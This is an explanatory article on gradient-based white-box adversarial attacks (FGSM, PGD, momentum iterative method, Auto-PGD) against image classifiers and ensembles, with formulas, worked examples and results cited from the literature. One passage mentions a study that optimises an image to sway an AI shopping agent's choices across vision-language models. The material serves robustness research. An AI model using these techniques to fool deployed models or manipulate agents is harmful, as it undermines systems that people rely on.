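# Gradient-based white-box attacks on one model and on ensembles, and how to compare them fairly

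## What does a white-box attacker try to do, to one model or to several?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph, and a change to its pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, turns a correct label into a wrong one. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently finding in 2013 that an attacker can search for such changes by following gradients.

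A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training, and can therefore compute those gradients exactly. The attacker changes only the input at the time of use, not the training data or the weights. NIST calls the assumption that the attacker knows the model very strong, but explains that it is studied because it tests a system against the worst case. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls the assumption realistic, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the original model.

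One defense against these attacks is to run several models together as an ensemble, in the hope that an input that fools one model won't fool the others. Attackers responded with methods that use the gradients of several models at once. Whether those methods beat the older ones depends on the definition of success, which varies between papers in this area.

### One model

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class it knows. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

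$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits for a picture of a cat are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts "cat".

The loss measures how badly the model did on an input whose true label is $y$. The common choice, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_y$, here about 0.41. If an attacker raises the dog logit from 1 to 3, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35 and the answer becomes "dog". The attacker wants to change the predicted label, but that label changes abruptly and gives no gradient to follow, so the attacker increases the loss instead, which changes smoothly.

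The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for every number in the picture, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change the weights and lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. Computing the input gradient once takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the model. Together these count as one gradient evaluation, a convenient unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

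With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the clean picture and $\delta$ for the change, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where $x+\delta$ must still be a valid picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the inner half of a larger problem, whose outer half is to choose weights that keep even the worst-case loss small. The attacker only has to deal with the inner half.

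The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ can be interpreted only with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of $\delta$. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) uses an l-infinity budget of 0.031 for small pictures and 0.062 for large ones, or roughly 8 and 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A small picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 3,072 numbers, and moving every one of them by 0.031 gives an l2 distance of about 1.7. An attacker with an l2 budget of 1.7 could instead switch two colour values from fully off to fully on and leave the rest unchanged. Neither norm matches human perception very well, as Carlini and Wagner conceded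 when they adopted both.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder, and how much harder depends on the label. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported each targeted result separately for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Most of the attacks compared below are untargeted. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that targeting can still be a useful way to search within an untargeted attack. The attacker steers towards one class after another and accepts any wrong label that results.

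Some attacks instead look for the smallest $\delta$ that changes the label. Such an attack gives a distance for each picture, and Scionis and colleagues use these distances to plot robustness against budget. They plot the whole curve because the curves for two models can cross, so which model seems safer can depend on the budget.

Two percentages summarise the outcome at a fixed budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model now gets wrong. The two add up to 100% if the attacker starts only from inputs the model classified correctly. Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 such pictures per attack, so every model began at 100% robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues count over the whole test set, including inputs the model got wrong before the attack. One of the ImageNet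 models that Mahmood and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 80.3%, so it would begin at 80.3% under the second convention.

Either way, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers because, according to NIST, pixel values vary continuously and gradient methods apply to them directly. Researchers have also attacked models of text, audio, video, malware and financial data, but there the altered input often has to meet further conditions. For instance, a changed sentence has to keep its meaning. Results on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a set of larger pictures in 1,000 classes, may not carry over to those settings.

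### Several models, one answer

An ensemble has to turn several outputs into one, and the rule it uses fixes what the attacker must achieve. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, write three of the common rules as a single formula. For members $f_1, \dots, f_M$,

$$f_E(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{ens}(f_m(x))$$

where "ens" leaves the logits as they are, or applies softmax to them, or replaces them with a single vote for the top class. The class with the highest total wins.

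When an ensemble averages its members' logits, the attacker only needs one wrong class to have a higher average logit than the true class, so most members can still be right. For example, if there are three members and two classes, and the true class leads by 1 in two members and trails by 3 in the third, its average lead is −1/3 and the ensemble is wrong. Yu and colleagues found that, in practice, their attack could fool ensembles of this kind while most members still answered correctly.

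If the ensemble averages probabilities, the attacker likewise needs a wrong class to have a higher average than the true one, but softmax limits how much any one member can contribute. In the example, the members give the true class probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, which average 0.503, so the ensemble still classifies the input correctly. If the attacker changes the input so that the true class's logit trails by 4 in the third member, the average drops to 0.493 and the ensemble misclassifies it.

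A majority vote ignores how confident the members are, so a single member can't change the result alone, however wrong it is. The attacker must get more votes for some wrong label than remain for the true one. With three members, two must make the same mistake, unless all three give different labels and the tie-break decides the result. Votes are also discrete, so the ensemble's output has no useful gradient. According to *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), the only method then in the literature was to attack the summed logits instead. But the example above shows that an input can fool the summed logits without fooling the vote, so if that attack fails, it is only weak evidence that the vote is safe. Yu and colleagues use a closer substitute, a softmax sharpened until each member's output is nearly a single vote.

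Some defences choose one member at random for each input. The attacker knows every member and the odds, but not which one the defence will draw. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, write the expected accuracy on an input as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \,\mathbb{1}\{f_i \text{ is correct}\}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the probability of drawing member $i$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 or 0. Success comes in fractions here. Fooling one of three equally likely members lowers expected accuracy from 1 to 2/3, and only an input that fools all three brings it to zero. Over a test set, the expected score is simply the average of the members' scores, which is why *ATHENA* (2020), a defence built from many weak ones, uses random choice as the baseline that its other rules have to beat.

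The last rule, which Mahmood and colleagues call absolute consensus, is to reject any input on which the members disagree. It is the hardest of the five to attack, because the attacker must make every member output the same wrong label. If three members label a picture of a cat "dog", "fox" and "wolf", all three are wrong, but the ensemble rejects the picture and the attack fails.

This rule also rejects clean images, which is why Mahmood and colleagues avoided it. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) chose a milder rule that rejects an input only when two or more labels tie for the most votes. Even so, on CIFAR-10 the option to reject raised their ensemble's robust accuracy from 63% to 82.3% and cut its clean accuracy from 96.2% to 82.9%. They also note that a defence that rejects everything is perfectly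 robust but useless.

### Counting successes over several models

Suppose an attacker crafts adversarial versions of ten pictures that ensemble members A, B and C all classify correctly. A misclassifies the adversarial versions of pictures 1 to 9, B those of 1 to 7, and C those of 5 to 8.

| What counts as success | Pictures that count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member is wrong (all-member success) | 5, 6, 7 | 30% |
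| The hardest member to fool, C, is wrong | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40% |
| Average over the three members | 20 errors in 30 answers | 67% |
| At least two members are wrong | 1 to 8 | 80% |
| At least one member is wrong | 1 to 9 | 90% |

The top three rows will follow this order for any number of members, provided all the rates come from the same adversarial pictures. A picture that fools every member also fools the member that is hardest to fool, so all-member success can't exceed success on that member, which in turn can't exceed the average across members. The fourth row, the highest possible success rate against a majority vote, can be above or below the average. If the ensemble instead rejected pictures on which its members disagree, the attack would succeed on at most 30% of pictures, and on fewer if the members' wrong labels differ.

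A reader can't calculate all-member success from the average either. An attack that fools exactly two of three members on every picture also averages 67%, but its all-member success is zero.

Mahmood and colleagues paired a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture in patches, with a large convolutional network. An attack crafted on the transformer alone fooled it every time, and the convolutional network misclassified the same pictures 26.3% of the time. If one of the two models is chosen at random, the attack succeeds 63.15% of the time on average. If the attack must fool both models, it succeeds 26.3% of the time. The paper describes the goal of its own multi-model attack as misclassification by all members, but it scores its ensembles by random choice, which gives the attacker a higher success rate.

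Rathbun and colleagues define an untargeted attack on several models as successful when every model misclassifies the same input and the change to that input stays within budget (all-member success). However, they maximise the sum of the models' losses. That sum can grow because one model's loss grows, so an attack may do very well on its objective while another model still classifies the input correctly.

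### Three uses of "ensemble attack"

The term "ensemble attack" is also confusing, because papers use it for three different things. The closest to the discussion so far is a multi-model attack, in which the attacker knows several models and uses all their gradients to search for one input that fools those same models.

A surrogate attack may run exactly like a white-box attack, but its target is a model whose gradients the attacker did not use. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gave the rationale that an input that fools several models may exploit a weakness that other models share. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also uses the term in this sense, averaging the logits of two known models and reporting success on others.

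Success against the known models is weak evidence that an attack will work on others. In *What's in the box?!* (2021), models whose gradients were used in the attack fell to nearly zero accuracy, while a model left out of it stayed considerably more accurate. Those models came from a defence designed to stop attacks on one model from working on another, so the gap is probably wider than usual. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), one of the cases outside image classification, also reports results on both known and other models. It optimises one picture against three vision-language models to sway what an AI agent selects in a web shop, then tests the picture on commercial models accessible only through their public interfaces.

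In its remaining sense, the phrase refers to a suite of different attacks on one model, which Scionis and colleagues call an "attack ensemble". AutoAttack, for example, is a standard suite that runs four attacks in turn. A suite succeeds on a picture if any of its attacks does, while all-member success requires every model to fail. Adding an attack to a suite therefore cannot lower the success rate, whereas adding a model to an all-member test cannot raise it if the adversarial pictures stay the same.

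## How do projected gradient descent and the momentum iterative method work?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum iterative method (MIM) both repeat a much simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient evaluation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined it as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

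The attack changes each pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$, increasing it if the loss rises with that value and decreasing it if the loss falls.

### The single step

The sign looks like a crude choice, because it throws away the size of each gradient entry. But if the loss is linear, it gives the best possible step under an l-infinity budget. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

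$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

and the attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible. The l-infinity norm limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so using the full $\epsilon$ on one pixel leaves just as much for the others. The best choice is therefore $+\epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ wherever it is negative, however small $g_i$ is. The loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the l1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries).

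Under an l2 budget the pixels share one allowance, so the attacker should spend more of it where the gradient is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$ can't exceed $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that value only if $\delta$ points along $g$. The best step is

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

and it raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_2$.

Suppose a linear classifier takes two pixels as input, the correct class leads by 0.35, and a change $\delta$ alters that lead by $3\delta_1 - \delta_2$. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The lead drops by 0.4 to −0.05, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. With an l2 budget of 0.1, the best change is about (−0.095, 0.032), which reduces the lead by only $0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$. The correct class still leads by 0.034, so the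 attack fails. This step is optimal because the model is linear, so any successful attack would need an l2 budget of more than about 0.111.

An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change the output more than an equal l2 budget does, and the gap grows with the number of pixels. For example, suppose a linear model has 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 0.031, the attacker can lower the output by 0.95 under the l-infinity norm but only 0.017 under the l2 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues used the l-infinity case to explain why adversarial examples exist. Thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large effect if they all push the output in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel.

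For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM also worked on neural networks, which are not linear. With the same $\epsilon$, one network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits from all ten classes. The researchers took this as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs.

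### Where the straight line fails

Later measurements went against that reading. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines starting at a picture. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the picture and its FGSM version lay on different pieces. The networks were also less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. So the gradient computed at the clean picture can become inaccurate well before the end of the step.

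In 2017 *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reported attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an l-infinity budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM fooled Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 72.3% of them, while an attack that took ten smaller steps fooled it on all of them. FGSM's success rate fell when the budget became large. That can't happen on a linear model, where a longer step in the same direction always does more damage.

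FGSM can also make a weak defence look strong. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large-budget FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD, so testing them only with FGSM would have made them look safe.

### Smaller steps and a way back into the budget

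The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. This is iterated FGSM, which *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues. It starts at $x_0 = x$ and applies

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. On the two-pixel classifier this gains nothing: the gradient is the same everywhere, so ten steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.1 does. Iteration helps only if the gradient changes along the way.

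After $T$ steps a pixel may have moved by as much as $T\alpha$, which can exceed the budget. The attacker can choose $\alpha$ small enough to rule this out, or can pull the picture back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely known attack toolkit, describes Kurakin and colleagues' method in the second form, with a correction after every step. Mathematicians call the correction a projection, written $\Pi$, and it gives the update rule of PGD:

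$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because optimisation methods usually minimise, and maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

For an l-infinity budget, the projection treats each number $z_i$ of the new picture on its own and clips it to the permitted interval:

$$\Pi_\infty(z)_i = \min\big(\max(z_i,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; 0),\; x_i + \epsilon,\; 1\big)$$

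The 0 and the 1 keep the result a valid picture. For an l2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change if it is too long and leaves its direction alone:

$$\Pi_2(z) = x + (z - x)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|z-x\|_2}\right)$$

The attacker then clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1. Clipping never moves a value farther from the original picture, so the result stays within budget. An l2 attack also replaces $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ in the update with $g/\|g\|_2$, for the reason derived above.

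Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a step has brought the total change in two pixels to (0.14, 0.06). The l-infinity projection returns (0.10, 0.06), because it limits each pixel separately and only the first exceeds 0.1. The l2 projection returns about (0.092, 0.039), because it limits the length of the whole change vector and so scales both values down by the same factor.

Changing every pixel by the same amount at each step is a disadvantage if the attacker wants to limit the total change. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) compared targeted attacks on ImageNet with the total perturbation held equal, and iterated FGSM needed the most iterations. They attribute this to the sign, which discards the information about which pixels matter most. The result doesn't count against using the sign under an l-infinity budget, because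 that budget doesn't limit the total change.

### Random starts and restarts

PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts at a random point inside the permitted region instead of at the clean image. That point may already lie at the edge of the region, where a step of any size can leave it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats clipping as necessary in PGD, both for this reason and because PGD does not limit the step size. Not every result labeled PGD uses the random start, which CleverHans lets users switch off.

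Because PGD can start from a random point, the attacker can also use restarts, running it several times from different starting points. Only one run needs to succeed, so extra runs, like extra attacks in a suite, can't lower the success rate. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because restarts explore more of the input space. The attack in that paper looks for the smallest change that works. Once it has found an adversarial example, it restarts from a random point half as far from the original picture as that example.

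Mądry and colleagues also used restarts to study the shape of the loss, and found many separate peaks of almost the same height. For each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Between two end points the loss dipped, but it stayed well above its value at a random point.

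From this they conjectured that attacks that use only gradients of the loss will not find much higher peaks than PGD does, and that a model robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attacks. They added that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

Even if the peaks are nearly equal, one run is not enough to measure robustness. The same paper reports the following results for an adversarially trained MNIST network with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The third column is the number of steps times the number of runs; an attacker who stops at the first success needs fewer total steps.

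| Steps per run | Runs | Gradient evaluations per picture, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

A tiny difference in loss can change the label of a picture close to the decision boundary, so small differences between peaks still lower the network's accuracy by almost four points. But the returns diminish quickly. Going from 40 evaluations to 100 lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, and going from 100 to 2,000 lowers it by another 2.5.

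An attacker also can't assume that a picture is safe because many restarts have failed. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) looks at four CIFAR-10 pictures on which PGD failed with 200 steps and 20 restarts, up to 4,000 gradient evaluations each. The MultiTargeted attack, which targets the wrong classes one at a time, succeeded on all four. The loss around these pictures was smooth, but it sloped the same way over a large part of the permitted region. PGD therefore tended to go in the same wrong direction wherever it started, which limits how much extra restarts can help. Four hand-picked pictures can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the choice of loss matters as well as the search.

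### Adding momentum

Iterated FGSM and PGD use only the current gradient at each step. MIM, which papers also call MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of the gradients so far and follows the sign of that sum. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced it with two updates:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

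Here $g_t$ is the running sum, which starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly the weight of old gradients shrinks. At $\mu = 0$ only the current gradient remains, and MIM becomes iterated FGSM. The usual value is $\mu = 1$, which gives every past gradient the same weight as the current one. MIM needs one gradient evaluation per step, just as PGD does, so momentum adds almost no computation. The l2 version steps along $g_{t+1}/\|g_{t+1}\|_2$ instead of the sign of $g_{t+1}$.

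MIM divides each gradient by its l1 norm before adding it to the sum. Gradients from different steps can differ greatly in size, and without the division a large one would dominate the sum. Iterated FGSM doesn't need the division because it uses only the sign of a single gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient is divided by a positive number. According to the paper, any other norm would also work.

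Suppose the gradients for two pixels at three successive steps are (3, −1), (−0.01, −0.03) and (−0.03, −0.01). Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives (0.75, −0.25), (−0.25, −0.75) and (−0.75, −0.25). With $\mu = 1$, the running sums are (0.75, −0.25), (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, −1.25). MIM therefore raises the first pixel at the first two steps and lowers it at the third, whereas iterated FGSM would lower it from the second step. Without the division, the sum after three steps would be (2.96, −1.04), and if later gradients equalled the third, the first pixel would keep rising for about a hundred more steps.

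Momentum's only effect is to delay the attack's turn after the gradient changes direction. This helps if the change came from a small bump in the loss that the attack would do better to pass over, but it wastes a step if the loss has really started to slope the other way.

### What the step size implies

The original MIM uses $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. The steps then add up to exactly $\epsilon$, so the attack can't exceed an l-infinity or l2 budget and needs no projection, apart from clipping to valid pixel values. But it reaches the edge of the permitted region only if every step goes the same way. With $\epsilon = 16$ and ten steps, each step changes a pixel by 1.6. If one step goes the wrong way, the pixel's total change is 12.8. If three do, it is 6.4, and 60% of the budget goes unused.

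Mądry and colleagues chose larger steps for PGD. On CIFAR-10 they took steps of 2 with a budget of 8. Starting from the clean image, a pixel could reach the edge of its range after four steps, and the projection would hold it there while other pixels kept moving. If its gradient later changed sign, the pixel could cross from −8 to +8 in eight steps, which is one more than a seven-step attack allows but well within a twenty-step attack. Robust accuracy on their wider CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty steps of the same size. Some of that drop may come from the chance to correct early mistakes, though the paper doesn't separate this from the other benefits of a longer search. Larger steps can also jump back and forth across a peak in the loss. Auto-PGD addresses this by changing the step size during the attack.

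Some papers report MIM results with a step size other than $\epsilon/T$. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* writes MIM with a free step size and clips the change at every step, as in PGD. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, print the formula with $\epsilon/T$, but for one set of experiments they report 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.031. Those steps add up to 0.4, about thirteen times the budget. Under the original rule, each step would have been less than 0.001. Two attacks reported as "MIM with 40 steps" can therefore differ greatly in their ability to recover from a bad start.

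### Momentum on the attacked model and on others

The 2017 experiments tested each attack on the model that supplied the gradients and on models that did not. All attacks had an l-infinity budget of 16, and the two iterated ones took ten steps. These are the attack success rates for pictures crafted on Inception v3, with the misclassifications of each model counted separately:

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
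|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MIM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum brought no detectable improvement on the attacked model. Iterated FGSM already succeeded on every picture with Inception v3, so there was no room to improve. When the other three models in the table were attacked instead, both iterated attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time, and their success rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. An undefended model is too easy a target under a generous budget to show which of two good white-box attacks is better.

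Later comparisons are more informative, but they don't agree on a winner. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, compared PGD, iterated FGSM and MIM at equal numbers of steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. MIM was the strongest of the three, although it was much weaker with only a few steps. They attribute its lead to momentum, but they kept each attack's original settings apart from the number of steps, so the attacks may also have differed in step size.

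Xu and colleagues gave MIM and PGD the same number of steps and the same step size, which isolates the effect of momentum better. They attacked spiking neural networks trained with adversarial training. The units of these networks output only 0 or 1, so the networks have no true gradient and the attacker must use an approximate one. With the best approximation for each attack, MIM succeeded more often than PGD on one CIFAR-10 network (41.0% against 38.7%) and less often on another (94.8% against 96.4%). The choice of approximation mattered far more. On the second network, MIM's success rate ranged from 16.9% to 94.8% depending on the approximation. These results are evidence against the claim that momentum always helps a white-box attacker, though spiking networks are unusual and the numbers may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

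MIM's transfer success rate, measured on models whose gradients it had not used, was roughly double that of iterated FGSM. Plain FGSM also transferred better than iterated FGSM, although it was a much weaker attack on Inception v3 itself. As the number of steps increased from one to ten, the transfer success of iterated FGSM gradually fell, while that of MIM stayed high.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* explains this by comparing an attack to training. The adversarial image corresponds to the model being trained, the attacked network to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. Iterated FGSM "overfits" in that it can settle in a small region that Inception v3 happens to misclassify but other networks do not. Momentum makes the path steadier, which the paper measured as greater similarity between the directions of successive updates. A steadier path may help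 the image get past such regions and reach a weakness that several networks share.

Another possible explanation the paper gives for MIM's better transfer is that its changes are larger in l2 norm. This is quite plausible given the step size. With $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$, a pixel gets near the edge of the budget only if it keeps moving in the same direction, so MIM may transfer better partly because it uses more of the budget that both attacks are allowed. MIM also transferred much better in the paper's l2 experiments, but these don't rule out the explanation, because steps of fixed total length also end further out when the path is straighter. A test of this explanation would have to let both attacks use their full budget.

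Whichever explanation is right, a white-box attacker has no reason to avoid the small regions that only one network gets wrong. Any misclassification by the attacked model counts, and an attack that skips these regions to look for a shared weakness may miss the only adversarial example within the perturbation budget. An attacker using a surrogate needs errors that the target shares, because an error peculiar to the surrogate won't fool the target. This is why people who craft attacks on several surrogates often add momentum. Transfer results therefore can't rank white-box attacks. FGSM's examples fooled Inception v4 more often than iterated FGSM's did, but FGSM left more than a quarter of the pictures correctly classified by the model it attacked.

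## What does Auto-PGD change?

PGD and MIM normally use a fixed step size, and often no single value works well. Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel, and the loss rises until the change reaches 0.03, then falls just as steeply. With steps of 0.02, the change goes from 0 to 0.02 and then to 0.04. The gradient now points back, so the attack returns to 0.02 and keeps alternating between 0.02 and 0.04, however many steps it takes. If the attacker halves the step size to 0.01, the next step reaches the peak at 0.03.

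Using tiny steps from the start would not solve this. With steps of 0.001, the attack would need thirty gradient evaluations to reach this peak. The loss on a real network has many peaks, and the attack would tend to climb the nearest one and stay there. The attacker needs large steps to find a good region and small steps to increase the loss further within it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposes Auto-PGD, which starts with a very large step and halves it when too few recent steps have raised the loss. It also argues that under fixed-step PGD the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of the attack's strength.

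### The algorithm

Auto-PGD's first step is an ordinary PGD step of size $2\epsilon$. Under an l-infinity budget, each pixel has a range of width $2\epsilon$, so a step of that size reaches or overshoots the edge from anywhere in the range, and projection returns any overshoot to the edge. An attack that starts from the clean picture therefore produces the FGSM picture after one step. Under an l2 budget, the first step is also $2\epsilon$ long but follows the normalised gradient.

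From the second step on, Auto-PGD adds momentum. With $\eta_k$ for the current step size, it first computes where PGD would go,

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta_k \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\big)$$

and then mixes that move with the previous one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 8 and the first step moved a pixel from 0 to 8. If the gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with a step of 16 jumps to −8. Auto-PGD takes three quarters of that move, adds a quarter of the previous one, and ends at 8 − 12 + 2 = −2. MIM with its usual setting gives every past gradient full weight, whereas in Auto-PGD the influence of an old move shrinks by a factor of four at each step. Croce and Hein wanted earlier moves to keep some influence because the early steps are large.

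Auto-PGD considers halving the step only at certain iterations, the checkpoints. In a run of $N$ iterations, checkpoint $j$ comes at iteration $\lceil (d_1 + \dots + d_j)\, N \rceil$, where $d_j$ is the share of the run that the $j$-th interval takes up:

$$d_1 = 0.22, \qquad d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

The first interval is 22% of the run, and each later one is three percentage points shorter until the length reaches its minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations this gives eight checkpoints:

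| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Steps that must have raised the loss | Step size afterwards, if every checkpoint halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | $\epsilon$ |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | $\epsilon/2$ |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | $\epsilon/4$ |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | $\epsilon/8$ |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | $\epsilon/16$ |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | $\epsilon/32$ |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | $\epsilon/64$ |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | $\epsilon/128$ |

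The loop in the published algorithm ends at iteration 99, so a halving at that iteration happens after the last step has been taken. The smallest step size that a run of 100 iterations can use is $\epsilon/64$.

The third column comes from the first of two conditions for halving the step size, which is met when fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the one-pixel example, only the first step raises the loss, because the loss is the same at 0.02 and 0.04. One rise in 22 steps is well below 75%, so the attack halves its step size at the first checkpoint.

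The second condition is that the attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher loss since then. This catches cycles that the first condition misses. An attack might raise the loss for three steps, return to its starting point on the fourth, and repeat this indefinitely. Exactly 75% of its steps would raise the loss, but the highest loss it has found would not increase after the first cycle.

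Either condition is enough to halve the step. Auto-PGD then returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there, because small steps are most useful near the best point found. Storing that point helps even in the one-pixel example, where steps of 0.02 with the momentum term take the change through 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.0275 and about 0.042. The attack reaches the peak at 0.03 by luck on its third step, then moves away. Auto-PGD still has the peak stored, while an attack that outputs its last point would lose it.

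None of this needs extra gradient evaluations, because the forward pass that precedes each gradient already gives the loss. Croce and Hein fixed all the constants above and used the same values for every network, which is why they call the attack parameter-free. The attacker still has to choose the loss, the number of restarts and $N$.

The choice of $N$ also affects a run from the start. With $N = 1{,}000$, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so an attacker who stops after 100 iterations has used steps of $2\epsilon$ throughout, unlike in a run planned for 100 iterations. In Croce and Hein's plots, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss.

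### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

The first experiment in the Auto-PGD paper used adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images each. PGD with Auto-PGD's momentum term ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$. Auto-PGD ran with six iteration budgets between 25 and 1,000. It reached the highest loss at every budget, and almost always the lowest robust accuracy.

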